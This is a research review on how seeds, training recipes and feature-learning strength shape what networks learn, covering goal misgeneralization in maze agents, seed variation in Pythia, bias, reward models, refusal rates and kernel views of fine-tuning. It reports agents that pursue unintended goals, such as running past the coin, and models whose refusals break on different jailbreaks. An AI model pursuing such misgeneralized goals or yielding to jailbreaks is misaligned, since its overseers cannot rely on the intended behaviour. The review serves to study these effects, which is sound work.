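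The same group found that in wider image networks, the weights can move in a larger share of directions with little effect on the outputs. Larger networks therefore seem to have more alternative solutions nearby, even though the earlier recurrent networks became more alike as they grew. Huang and colleagues infer from both findings that as models grow, the set of solutions gets larger but training reaches a narrower part of it. If so, agreement across seeds depends on the training recipe as well as the task, and a developer who changes the loss or the optimizer would need to test for agreement again.

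## Reinforcement-learning agents whose goals change with the seed

The recurrent networks all had the same correct answer to learn, so they could differ only in how far their answers were from it. Reinforcement-learning agents can also differ in which goals they pursue. These agents act and collect rewards, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Several groups have measured such agents' learned values by offering them choices that never came up in training. The groups varied the seed or the training levels, but not the training regime.

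### The coin, the cheese and the yellow line

Langosco, Koch and colleagues described the coin agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels. When they then moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. The researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

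Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable to test whether the agent's goal was to reach the wall or to keep moving right. The agent went straight through all 114 times it got there. The network has a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, so anyone inferring the agent's goal from it would have wrongly expected the agent to stop there.

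Making the goal unambiguous in just 2 per cent of the training levels, by putting the coin in a random place, made the agents run past it much less often, and a larger share of such levels reduced this further. Agents trained without any such levels still missed the coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so the coin had some influence on them.

In a maze game, the agent was a mouse and the reward was a piece of cheese, always in the upper right corner. These agents learned to go to the corner. When the cheese was instead placed at random within a region around the corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Placing the cheese near the corner probably does little to discourage corner-seeking, because a mouse that heads for the corner still ends up close to the cheese.

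In another version of the maze, the goal during training was a yellow line in a random place. In the test, the agent could go to a yellow gem or a red line, and it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. Langosco and colleagues report that the agents' behaviour in each experiment was consistent across several seeds.

### A hundred agents from one recipe

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the yellow-line experiment with far more agents. They first found a flaw in the original experiment, where the program shrinks each image before the agent receives it. This made the lines vanish about half the time but the gems only about 20 per cent of the time, so some of the apparent preference for the gem may have come from agents that could not detect the red line.

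They built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 squares with pure colours and no dead ends. Training an agent took 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000. Most conditions had 100 agents that differed only by seed, which set both the starting weights and the training levels. They then tested each agent on the same 1,000 new levels, each containing two objects.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek had to measure skill and preference separately. They measured skill by the number of steps an agent took to reach an object. A typical trained agent took 4, while one that moved at random took 96. They measured preference as the share of levels in which the agent reached a given object first. A skilled agent walked over an invisible object by accident about 20 per cent of the time, so they counted 80 per cent as a full preference.

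Most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. But when a green line replaced the red one, many of the same agents chose the line and others chose the gem. Most of them were as skilled as before. A developer who had run only the red-line test would have concluded that the seed hardly mattered.

The split makes sense once one looks at the agents' input. A colour image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel. On a black background, the objects appear as follows:

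| Object | In the red channel | In the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Line | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |

Given a green line and a yellow gem, an agent that relies on the green channel goes to the line, which looks exactly like its training goal in that channel, so it seems to follow shape. Given a red line and a yellow gem, it goes to the gem, the only one of the two visible in that channel, so it seems to follow colour. An agent that relies on the red channel does the reverse.

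The original backgrounds contained more of some colours than others, which may be why the red and green tests gave such different results. With black backgrounds, the results of the two tests were much more similar. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, presumably because they used both channels.

If the channel explains the choice between gem and line, agents that prefer green lines to red ones should also prefer the yellow gem to a red line. A regression across the 100 agents supported this, with the first preference accounting for 56 per cent of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56).

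The channel account leaves a good deal unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so shape apparently mattered to it as well. The account also fails for 100 agents trained to reach a red line on a black background. Only the red channel shows that line, and a yellow line looks identical in that channel. Yet when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly. Ramanauskas and Şimşek don't know why, but they noticed that these agents seemed to avoid pure green and blue lines, perhaps treating them as walls. If so, the green in the yellow line may have deterred some of them.

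### Rare agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three color channels, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one highly skilled agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another agent did worse than random movement when both objects were pure red, green or blue lines, but was strongly drawn to purple lines.

The search for oddities covered many measurements, so it isn't surprising that some turned up. But each preference is measured over 1,000 levels, so a strong one is unlikely to be a measurement error. The rate is much less certain, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000.

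Small samples will usually miss agents like these. If 1 run in 500 produces one, a developer who trains 20 agents has about a 4 per cent chance of seeing it, and would need about 1,500 runs for a 95 per cent chance. Close agreement among 20 seeds is therefore weak evidence about the worst agent, even though it is good evidence about the typical one.

### Why reward leaves the goal open

A training task is *underspecified* when different solutions do equally well on it. For example, the coin agent does equally well on its training levels whether it seeks the coin or the end of the level. Training on more levels of the same kind would favor neither goal, so something other than reward has to determine which one the agent learns.

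The encoding of the input may be one cause, since the yellow line had two equally good channels only because of how computers store colour. The size of the objects may also matter. In the largest of the original mazes, an object covered only one to four pixels in the image the agent received, which left little shape to learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, drew each maze square with 16 by 16 pixels, and shape generally influenced their agents' choices more than colour did, so a preference for colour over shape is not a general rule.

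Another candidate is a bias towards features that are easy to learn. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a version of this for a small classifier. When an easy cue predicts the label strongly enough, it competes with and eventually suppresses the harder, correct feature.

Agents show a similar order of learning. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained agents to find cheese that was in the top left corner in some levels and in a random place in the rest. The agents first moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. Many then headed for the corner and picked up the cheese if it was on the way. They went straight to the cheese only later.

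Their theory describes an idealized learner that weighs reward against simplicity. It prefers corner-seeking when

λ_cheese − λ_corner > (n / log n) × (G_corner − G_cheese)

λ measures a policy's complexity, roughly how precisely the weights must be set for it to work. G is regret, the average shortfall from the best possible reward, and n is the number of episodes seen. If the cheese is always in the corner, both policies have the same regret and the right-hand side is zero, so the learner favors the simpler policy however long training lasts. If the cheese is elsewhere in a few levels, the learner eventually switches to cheese-seeking, but halving the number of such levels slightly more than doubles the data it needs. Elliott and colleagues have not proved that gradient descent follows this rule, though its stages occurred in the predicted order.

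The encoding and the bias towards easy features help set the probability p that a run produces a coin-seeker, and the seed determines how a particular run turns out. The seed has little effect when one goal is much easier to learn, as "keep moving right" seems to be, because p is then near 0 or 1. It matters a great deal when p is near one half, which happens when two options are almost equally easy, like the red and green channels.

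Brown and Young's results suggest that the seed often matters less than the training history. They trained 298 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, some on one goal and then another, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. They then used a model with the same 57 parameters for every agent to predict, from the training history alone, which object an agent would favour. The model was right in about 88 per cent of pairs, excluding near-ties, or 79 per cent when Brown and Young considered only the trials in which the agent reached an object. Each agent had a single seed, so Brown and Young could not measure the seed's effect directly. But if the seed had determined most preferences, the training history could not have predicted them this well.

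The agents' preferences depended partly on their training history, in a way that could be forecast. Agents still favoured features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, the agents valued it more and learned less about the second goal's new features.

### Choosing levels that tell the goals apart

A developer can also remove the ambiguity. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, compared ordinary training, which maximizes average reward, with training that concentrates on the levels where the agent's reward falls furthest short of the best achievable.

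Suppose the cheese is worth 1 point and is away from the corner in 1 per cent of levels. A corner-seeker that misses the cheese in all of those levels loses only 0.01 points on average, so a training run that gets within 0.01 of the best possible score can still produce a corner-seeker. But if an opponent picks the levels to make the agent's regret as large as possible, it will always pick levels where the cheese is away from the corner, and the corner-seeker will lose the full point.

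*Minimax regret* training optimizes an agent against an opponent that picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose maximum shortfall is within ε of the lowest achievable is also within ε of the best possible average reward, for any mix of the available levels. Ordinary training has no such guarantee when few levels reveal whether the agent learned the intended goal.

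In practice, their program kept a store of levels with high estimated regret and trained on them repeatedly. They tested it on three maze tasks:

- With cheese usually in the corner, ordinary training produced corner-seekers until about 10 per cent of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The regret-based methods worked with 1 per cent, and some with less.
- With cheese usually on a dish, ordinary training already worked when about 1 per cent of levels separated the two.
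- In a task with keys and chests, ordinary training again needed about 10 per cent. One regret-based method did worse than ordinary training because it underestimated how much reward was available in the revealing levels.

The strongest method made small edits to stored levels and used the exact best possible score for each. It worked well in all three tasks even when only 1 level in 100,000 was revealing. It worked with no revealing levels only if the edits could create some.

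The developer doesn't have to know the wrong goal in advance, but the level generator must be able to produce situations that expose it, and the reward must be correct in those situations. The published scores are averages over seeds. They show that the choice of levels can steer agents towards the intended goal, but they don't show how often individual agents still learned the wrong one.

### The missing comparison of regimes

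No published study appears to have varied feature-learning strength (γ) and measured the goals that agents learned. The closest is *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025), which varied γ in networks that judged whether two symbols were the same. Rich networks learned weights suited to comparing symbols and, after training on enough symbols, did as well as possible on new ones. For lazy networks, the number of training symbols needed could grow as the square of the input's dimension. The regime affected generalization, but the task had a correct answer, so the study did not measure preferences.

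Ordinary agents probably don't train in the lazy regime. *Collective variables of neural networks* (2024) tracked the tangent kernel of a game-playing agent and found that it changed sharply after about 1,000 episodes. But nobody seems to have tracked the kernel in agents whose goals they also tested.

Lazy agents might not all learn the same goal either. In *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026) worked out the infinitely wide lazy limit for one kind of reinforcement learning and tested it in a small grid world. The kernel stays fixed, but the result still depends on which training data are used and in what order. An agent's own moves determine much of its data, so two lazy agents could diverge even with the untrained function f₀ cancelled.

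The 5 by 5 maze would suit the missing experiment well. Someone could train agents to reach a yellow line on a black background at five values of γ, say 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, with 100 seeds each. At 40 minutes per agent, the 500 runs would take about 330 hours of graphics-processor time, roughly as much as eight agents in the original maze. Lazy agents might take longer to train. A fair comparison would need several precautions:

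- Use μP, tune the learning rate separately for each γ, and compare agents only when they are equally skilled.
- Run each setting with and without the initial output subtracted. With it subtracted, every agent starts by choosing all moves with equal probability.
- In some runs, vary the starting weights while keeping the training levels fixed, and in others do the reverse.
- Measure the kernel before and after training to check that the low-γ agents really were lazy.

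Each agent would then choose between a green line and a red line, and between each of these and a yellow gem. The experimenter would need to compare the whole spread of preferences at each γ, not just the average. If 100 agents each pick green half the time, the average is the same as if 50 always pick green and 50 always pick red, but only the second group has goals that depend on the seed. With 100 agents per setting, a change from 50 to 70 per cent choosing green would be distinguishable from chance, but a change from 50 to 60 per cent would not.

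Theory suggests that goals may become less reproducible as γ rises, even though richer training reduced the variation between seeds in the one-point example. Random starting weights favour neither the red nor the green channel on average, so wide lazy agents with f₀ cancelled should rely on both and have only weak preferences. Rich training can amplify a small early advantage for one channel, so more agents might develop a strong preference for one colour, which would depend on the seed. If preferences instead became more similar across seeds as γ rose, that would be the first direct evidence that feature learning makes goals more reproducible.

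## Language models pretrained several times from different seeds

Training a hundred maze agents is cheap, but few groups can afford to train a large language model even twice. Most of the cost is in pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on much less data so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests. Since 2021, several groups have repeated pretraining with new seeds, though none varied the training regime. Their models reach similar accuracy but often answer particular questions differently, and some measures of bias and preference vary far more than accuracy does.

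### Fifty runs of one recipe

Pythia is a family of language models with public training data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs across the five smallest model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. With the original runs, this makes ten runs at each size, each with a different seed that sets its starting weights and data order.

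Models of the same size had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, apart from two runs. They agreed less on individual answers. The study measured this with Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two science tests, κ between seeds settled at about 0.5. If the questions have four options and the models use them equally often, chance agreement is 25 per cent, so a κ of 0.5 means two models give the same answer 62.5 per cent of the time.

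Agreement peaked early, at about 0.7 near step 1,000 of 143,000, when the models were only just starting to do better than chance. They probably agreed because they all started with the same wrong default answers, so strong agreement early in training is weak evidence of what they will agree on later.

Simple classifiers trained on the models' hidden activity could recover facts about language, such as a word's part of speech. Their performance changed over training in nearly the same way at every model size, with an average correlation of 0.99 between sizes. Researchers can therefore use small models to estimate when a larger one will learn this kind of information.

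The two exceptions were 410-million-parameter runs in which the loss suddenly spiked and accuracy dropped. Statistics of their weights, such as average size and spread, differed from those of the other runs long before accuracy fell. The two runs could also be identified using patterns fitted to most of the smaller models. But predicting final accuracy reliably required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, too late to save much computation.

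### Agreement that falls while every model improves

Multiple-choice answers discard most of what a language model computes, which is a probability for every possible next token. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared these probabilities directly. They define convergence on a piece of text s as

conv(s) = −E[ Σ_w p(w | s) log( p(w | s) / q(w | s) ) ]

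Here p and q are the predictions of two models trained from different seeds, w runs over the possible next tokens, and E is the average over pairs of seeds. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. Suppose only two tokens are possible and p gives each a probability of 0.5. The divergence is 0.02 if q gives them 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.51 if q gives them 0.9 and 0.1.

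Using five seeds at each Pythia size, they found four phases:

| Training steps | Agreement between seeds | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Steady | Nearly equal probabilities for all tokens |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | Each token's overall frequency, whatever the context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | Predictions that begin to use context |
| After 2,000 | Rises slowly in larger models | Predictions that use context more stably |

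The models' average loss kept falling even as models trained from different seeds diverged. This is possible because models that only predict token frequencies all perform poorly in the same way. Once they start using context, each can improve on different sentences first.

Larger models trained from different seeds became similar again faster. The smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. On rare tokens, models differed more at the end of training than before it. They agreed well on function words such as "the" and "would", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, which include most words that express a judgement, such as "cruel" or "fair". Good average agreement could therefore hide disagreement on the words that matter for values, though Fehlauer and colleagues did not test such words separately.

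### Averages that hide two groups of runs

The seed can also affect whether a model acquires an ability at all. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, separating runs that could add the longer numbers from runs that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped.

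The choice of summary matters. Suppose, for example, that a failed run scores 5, a successful run scores 85, and larger models succeed more often.

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score | Chance that two seeds agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 13 | 5 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 29 | 5 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 41 | 5 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 61 | 85 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 77 | 85 | 0.82 |

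The average climbs smoothly, although no run scores near 41. A developer who trains one model at each size has a 57 per cent chance of seeing a single clean jump from 5 to 85, which could come at any of four places, and a 41 per cent chance of seeing the score fall at least once as the models grow. The average would also jump, from 9 to 81, if the share of successes went from 0.05 to 0.95 between neighbouring sizes. In both cases, only the individual scores would show the two groups.

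To look for this in a real language model without pretraining one from scratch, Zhao and colleagues replaced the weights in the final attention layer and output layer of pretrained Qwen2.5 models with random ones. They then trained 80 copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model on news mixed with exam questions. When questions made up 5 per cent of the data, nearly all copies scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10 per cent, some still scored near zero, while others scored 25 per cent, the score for guessing, or higher. When questions made up more than 20 per cent of the data, every copy scored about 25 per cent or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter model already did so at 10 per cent.

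A continuous measure of loss on the questions also had more than one peak, so these clusters were not an artefact of marking answers right or wrong. The ordinary training loss had only one peak, so a developer who watched only that loss would not see that the runs had split.

The grammar experiment in the same paper is closer to the problem of learned goals. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted either of two rules. One rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Both rules turn "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" But for "My unicorn that can sing does move", the first rule gives the correct question, "Does my unicorn that can sing move?", while the second starts the question with "Can".

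With 80 seeds per setting, many runs followed one of the two rules almost perfectly. Adding sentences whose structure favoured the correct rule made more runs learn it, but some still learned the wrong one even when all the sentences of this kind favoured the correct rule. Larger models applied a rule more consistently within a run but differed more sharply between runs. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent and some scored zero, while three-layer models mostly scored around 70 per cent, applying neither rule consistently.

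### Social bias across seeds

The first large test of a value-like trait across pretraining seeds used BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained it 25 times and trained a small classifier on top of each copy to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy hardly changed between seeds, at 62.6 ± 1.2 per cent. The classifiers also tended to link occupations with women or men, and the correlation between these links and real employment statistics ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Part of this spread came from the small classifiers, but much of it came from the pretraining seed.

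*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports less dramatic results than earlier work. It measures the percentage of sentence pairs in which the 410-million-parameter Pythia model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a non-stereotyped one. Across ten seeds, the standard deviation of this score was only 1.21 points on one benchmark and 0.84 on another. Scores for individual categories of stereotype varied more. On the first benchmark, the overall scores spanned 3.94 points, but those for stereotypes about physical appearance spanned 19.44.

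Some of that wider spread may arise because several categories have fewer than 100 pairs. If a category had 70 pairs and each result varied with the seed like a coin toss, the scores of ten models would typically span about 18 points, even if no model was more biased than the others in general. For the same reason, van der Wal and colleagues attribute the variation in their own gender-bias scores mainly to unreliable tests. The results are consistent with a stable overall tendency to prefer stereotypes, with the seed affecting many individual cases.

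Variation between seeds also makes it harder to identify the effect of the training data. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 data recipes using one run of each. A mixture of two text collections scored 63.49 per cent, while the collections alone scored 60.97 and 61.92. If these models vary between seeds as much as the Pythia models did, two runs of the same recipe would typically differ by about 1.2 points, so the mixture's 1.57-point lead over the higher-scoring collection could easily be due to chance.

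### Reward models and refusals

Bias scores record which sentence a model assigns a higher probability, which is only loosely a preference. A reward model is closer to a learned value, since it is built to rank outcomes. Developers train it on human judgements to score possible responses, then use the scores to train or steer another model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. They made five reward models from each copy, giving 25 per task and size.

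On familiar data, the 25 reward models performed almost identically. The largest ones matched human judgements of summaries 71.4 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 new responses, they ranked different ones first more than half the time, at every size. Reward models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often. The disagreement grew when a language model was trained to score highly on one of the reward models, because its responses moved further from the data that people had judged.

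Averaging reward models from different pretraining seeds worked better than using a single one. At the largest size, a separate evaluator preferred summaries chosen by the average to ordinary ones 90 per cent of the time, compared with 85.3 per cent for summaries chosen by a single reward model. Averaging couldn't remove errors that the reward models shared. In one task, about 8 per cent of the responses that people had judged were lists, but about half of the language model's answers were lists after training against the average of five reward models.

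Refusals show a similar split between overall tendency and individual cases. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 75 pretrained models with 1 billion parameters, three seeds for each of 25 data recipes. They repeated the safety training with a second seed, making 150 models, and recorded how often each refused each of about 3,200 harmful requests. The table shows how closely two models' refusal rates matched across requests.

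| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 0.984 |
| The same data and pretraining seed, in separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same data, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither data nor pretraining seed | 0.779 |

Most of the drop in correlation comes from pretraining again, and also changing the data lowers it only a little further. Even the lowest correlation is high, partly because some requests are harder for any of these models to refuse.

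The second row comes from two reruns of a single model. They began with identical weights and saw the same data in the same order, but parallel processors can round and add numbers slightly differently each time. These tiny differences made the reruns almost as unlike the original, and each other, as models from new seeds. This fits the sensitivity to early disturbances that Kwok and colleagues found. A developer who wants to preserve a model's exact pattern of refusals therefore has to save the weights, because retraining with the same seed and data won't recreate it.

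A model's overall refusal rate was more predictable from the data. By rough estimate, the recipe accounted for 49 per cent of the variation between models, the pretraining run for 32 per cent and the safety-training seed for 19 per cent. One run per recipe is still a weak basis for a forecast. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, they got the order wrong 23.4 per cent of the time, judged against the averages of six models per recipe.

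Even a small difference in text at the end of pretraining can affect how a model responds to later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) tested branches of one pretraining run that differed only in about the last 1 per cent of their training text. The branches refused at similar rates after their first fine-tuning, but at different rates after a further round of identical training.

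### Whether one intervention works on every seed

A trait can vary between seeds and still respond reliably to an intervention. Sellam and colleagues trained each of their 25 models further on text in which they had randomly swapped "he" and "she". The correlation between the models' gender associations and employment statistics fell from 0.42 to 0.26 on average, and it fell for most seeds. The final values still ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, so some models remained more biased after the extra training than others had been before it. A developer could have predicted the direction of the change much better than a model's final correlation.

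The results of other interventions depend heavily on the particular run. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned a "teacher" model to favour an animal, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a "student" on those lists. The student can pick up the preference even though the lists never mention animals. They counted the preference as transferred only when the student favoured the animal more than any comparison student taught by an unbiased teacher did.

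When teacher and student started as the same 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the preference transferred in 97 per cent of runs. In these runs, the student's probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two models shared starting weights but had seen their pretraining data in a different order, transfer fell to 47 per cent and the typical rise to 6 points. With the same data order but different starting weights, the figures were 16 per cent and 1.9 points. The starting weights thus still affected how a model responded to this intervention after pretraining had finished. In the refusal study, by contrast, sharing only the starting weights made no detectable difference.

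Steering vectors also transfer poorly. A steering vector is a fixed pattern that a developer adds to a model's hidden activity to shift its output, for example towards positive sentiment. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) tested three vectors built from one seed of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. In other seeds, the vectors changed the output 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original seed. A larger change does not mean better steering, since a vector that represents nothing in a model can still disrupt its output. A developer would probably have to build a new vector for each training run.

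### The limits of the repeated runs

These models are far smaller than the ones companies deploy. The PolyPythias stop at 410 million parameters, the refusal study at 1 billion and the reward models at 3 billion. A separate group pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models from different seeds but did not release the checkpoints. Some kinds of agreement increase with size, as agreement between the Pythia models' predictions did, but the reward models still disagreed at the largest size tested. In the grammar experiment, larger models could split more sharply.

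The results provide almost no evidence about lazy and rich training. No group varied the feature-learning strength γ. Unlike μP, the Pythia recipe does not hold γ fixed across model sizes, so a change of regime may explain part of the better agreement among larger Pythia models.

Evidence about values is also narrow, covering stereotypes, rankings of responses, refusals and an implanted liking for an animal. No published study appears to compare moral choices across pretraining seeds. Making that comparison at several values of γ would take a lot of compute for large models. Each of the unreleased 7-billion-parameter runs took about 15,000 A100 GPU-hours, so ten seeds at each of five values would take about 750,000.

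## Whether fine-tuning a language model is lazy

Pretraining gives a language model its knowledge and many of its habits, but much of what a deployed model favours and refuses comes from later training. Developers fine-tune the model on example conversations, then often use reinforcement learning to reward responses that score well. This later training starts from weights that already work well and may change them only slightly. If it is lazy, a developer could predict the effects of fine-tuning using a kernel computed from the pretrained model.

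Lazy fine-tuning should also be highly reproducible, because every run can start from the same pretrained model instead of its own random f₀. The close match in refusals between models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model is consistent with this. But it doesn't prove that safety training is lazy, since runs that share their early training can agree closely even when training isn't lazy.

The studies that bear on the question measure the training regime, mostly on tasks with correct answers. They don't measure values.

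### How training on one prompt changes the answer to another

A developer can compute the tangent kernel K at the pretrained weights θ_pre with the same formula as at random starting weights. Let f be a single number that the model computes for a prompt, such as its score for refusing minus its score for complying. One small step of gradient descent on prompt A then changes the output on another prompt B by about

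Δf(B) ≈ −η χ K(A, B)

where η is the learning rate and χ is how fast the loss on A rises as f(A) rises. Training on A therefore spills over to B in proportion to the similarity of their gradients.

Take three prompts with invented similarities. A asks how to break into a house, B how to steal a car, and C how to kill a frozen program. Each has similarity 1 to itself. The similarity is 0.8 between A and B, 0.5 between A and C (they share a violent vocabulary, say), and 0.3 between B and C. The model starts with a score of −1 on all three, so it complies, and a positive score means that it refuses. If training is lazy and uses squared error, the kernel solution gives these scores:

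| Training examples | House (A) | Car (B) | Program (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Refuse A | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Refuse A, answer C | 1 | 0.73 | −1 |

After training on A alone, the model refuses to help steal a car (B), though no training example mentioned cars. It also becomes about equally likely to answer or refuse the prompt about the frozen program (C). Adding C to the training set as a prompt to answer fixes this and slightly strengthens the refusal on B. The refusal strengthens because training now has to make larger updates on A to offset the effect of C, and B resembles A more than it resembles C.

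A developer could fill in such a table before training, but only if the similarities stayed fixed.

A language model computes a score for every possible next token, so the similarity between two texts is a table of numbers rather than a single number. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) splits this table into two parts. One depends only on how similar the model's final hidden features are for the two texts, and the other depends on how those features change with the weights. The features pointed in similar directions across samples, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B.

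When features are crowded together, some of the spillover to other contexts is indiscriminate. Tomihari proves that if no two feature vectors point in opposing directions, the feature-similarity part of a rewarded update boosts the token the model produced more than any other token in every context. Any finer distinction between contexts has to come from the other part of the kernel.

### Fourteen tasks and the wording of the prompt

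In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) ran the first systematic test on a language model. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks. They used 16 or 64 training examples per class and repeated each test on five random draws of examples.

Most of the experiments turned the task into filling in a blank. For a film review, the program added "It was" and a blank, then compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". Malladi and colleagues said that a task showed kernel behaviour if it passed three checks:

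- Kernel regression, using only the pretrained model's gradients, reached at least 90 per cent of the score from fine-tuning.
- The straight-line approximation of the fine-tuned model gave at least half of the improvement.
- The kernel's entries changed, on average, by less than twice their original size.

The kernel could solve 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 showed kernel behaviour. These accuracies are for 16 examples per class and ordinary gradient descent:

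| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 89.0% | 88.3% |
| Is a sentence subjective? (Subj) | 88.5% | 88.6% |
| Does one sentence imply another? (SNLI) | 65.7% | 57.8% |
| What type of answer does a question want? (TREC) | 80.3% | 56.0% |

Five tasks consistently failed to show kernel behaviour: TREC, MPQA (the polarity of short phrases), and three tasks about how two sentences relate, MNLI, SNLI and QNLI. Malladi and colleagues suspect the prompts were the cause. The TREC prompt was only a colon, which gives the model almost no information about the task. In MNLI and SNLI, joining two sentences with "Maybe" produced ungrammatical text. The sentiment prompt suits a full sentence, but MPQA examples often contain only a word or two.

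The prompt also mattered in a direct comparison between the kernel and fine-tuning. When a new output layer replaced the blank, the kernel fell up to 16 percentage points behind fine-tuning on tasks where it trailed by only 3 points with a prompt.

Malladi and colleagues prove that fine-tuning becomes lazy as a pretrained model gets wider, provided that wider models do better on the task before any fine-tuning and an infinitely wide one would solve it perfectly. This happens because the model needs only a slight adjustment. By the same reasoning, training that strengthens a tendency the model already has should be lazier than training that reverses one. They didn't test this on values, and their results don't always fit the theory. The pretrained model was already much better than chance on MNLI and SNLI, where the kernel failed, but near chance on QNLI, which the kernel could often solve.

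The thresholds are also lenient for forecasting. A straight-line approximation can pass while capturing only half of the improvement, and a kernel entry can almost triple without failing the third check.

The right kernel depends on the optimizer too. Developers usually fine-tune with Adam, which early in training behaves much like a rule that uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient. Malladi and colleagues derive the matching kernel:

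K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · sign(∇f(x′))

Here x′ is the training example. Spillover is no longer symmetric. If the gradients are (1, 1) for A and (3, 0) for B, then K is 3 when we train on A and measure the output for B, but 1 when we train on B and measure the output for A.

### A penalty that holds the weights in place

If fine-tuning isn't lazy on its own, a developer can make it lazier. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights:

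total loss = task loss + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ_pre‖²

Their evidence is therefore partly about laziness that the penalty imposes, and it says less about ordinary fine-tuning than the title suggests. They prove, for squared error and gradient descent, that the distance the weights travel by time t is at most a constant times

(1 − e^(−λt)) / λ

Without the penalty, this factor equals t, so the bound grows throughout training. With λ = 0.1, the factor never exceeds 10. But the bound on the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and those of its linearized version still grows with time.

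They tested the penalty on RoBERTa-base, training small add-on weights called low-rank adapters. The table shows how far the weights moved, the divergence between the predictions of the fine-tuned and linearized models, and the fine-tuned model's accuracy. The task in CoLA is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

| λ | CoLA distance | CoLA divergence | CoLA accuracy | SST-2 distance | SST-2 divergence | SST-2 accuracy |
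|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.210 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 0.540 | 91.6% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.179 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 0.545 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.138 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 0.433 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.106 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 0.320 | 89.3% |

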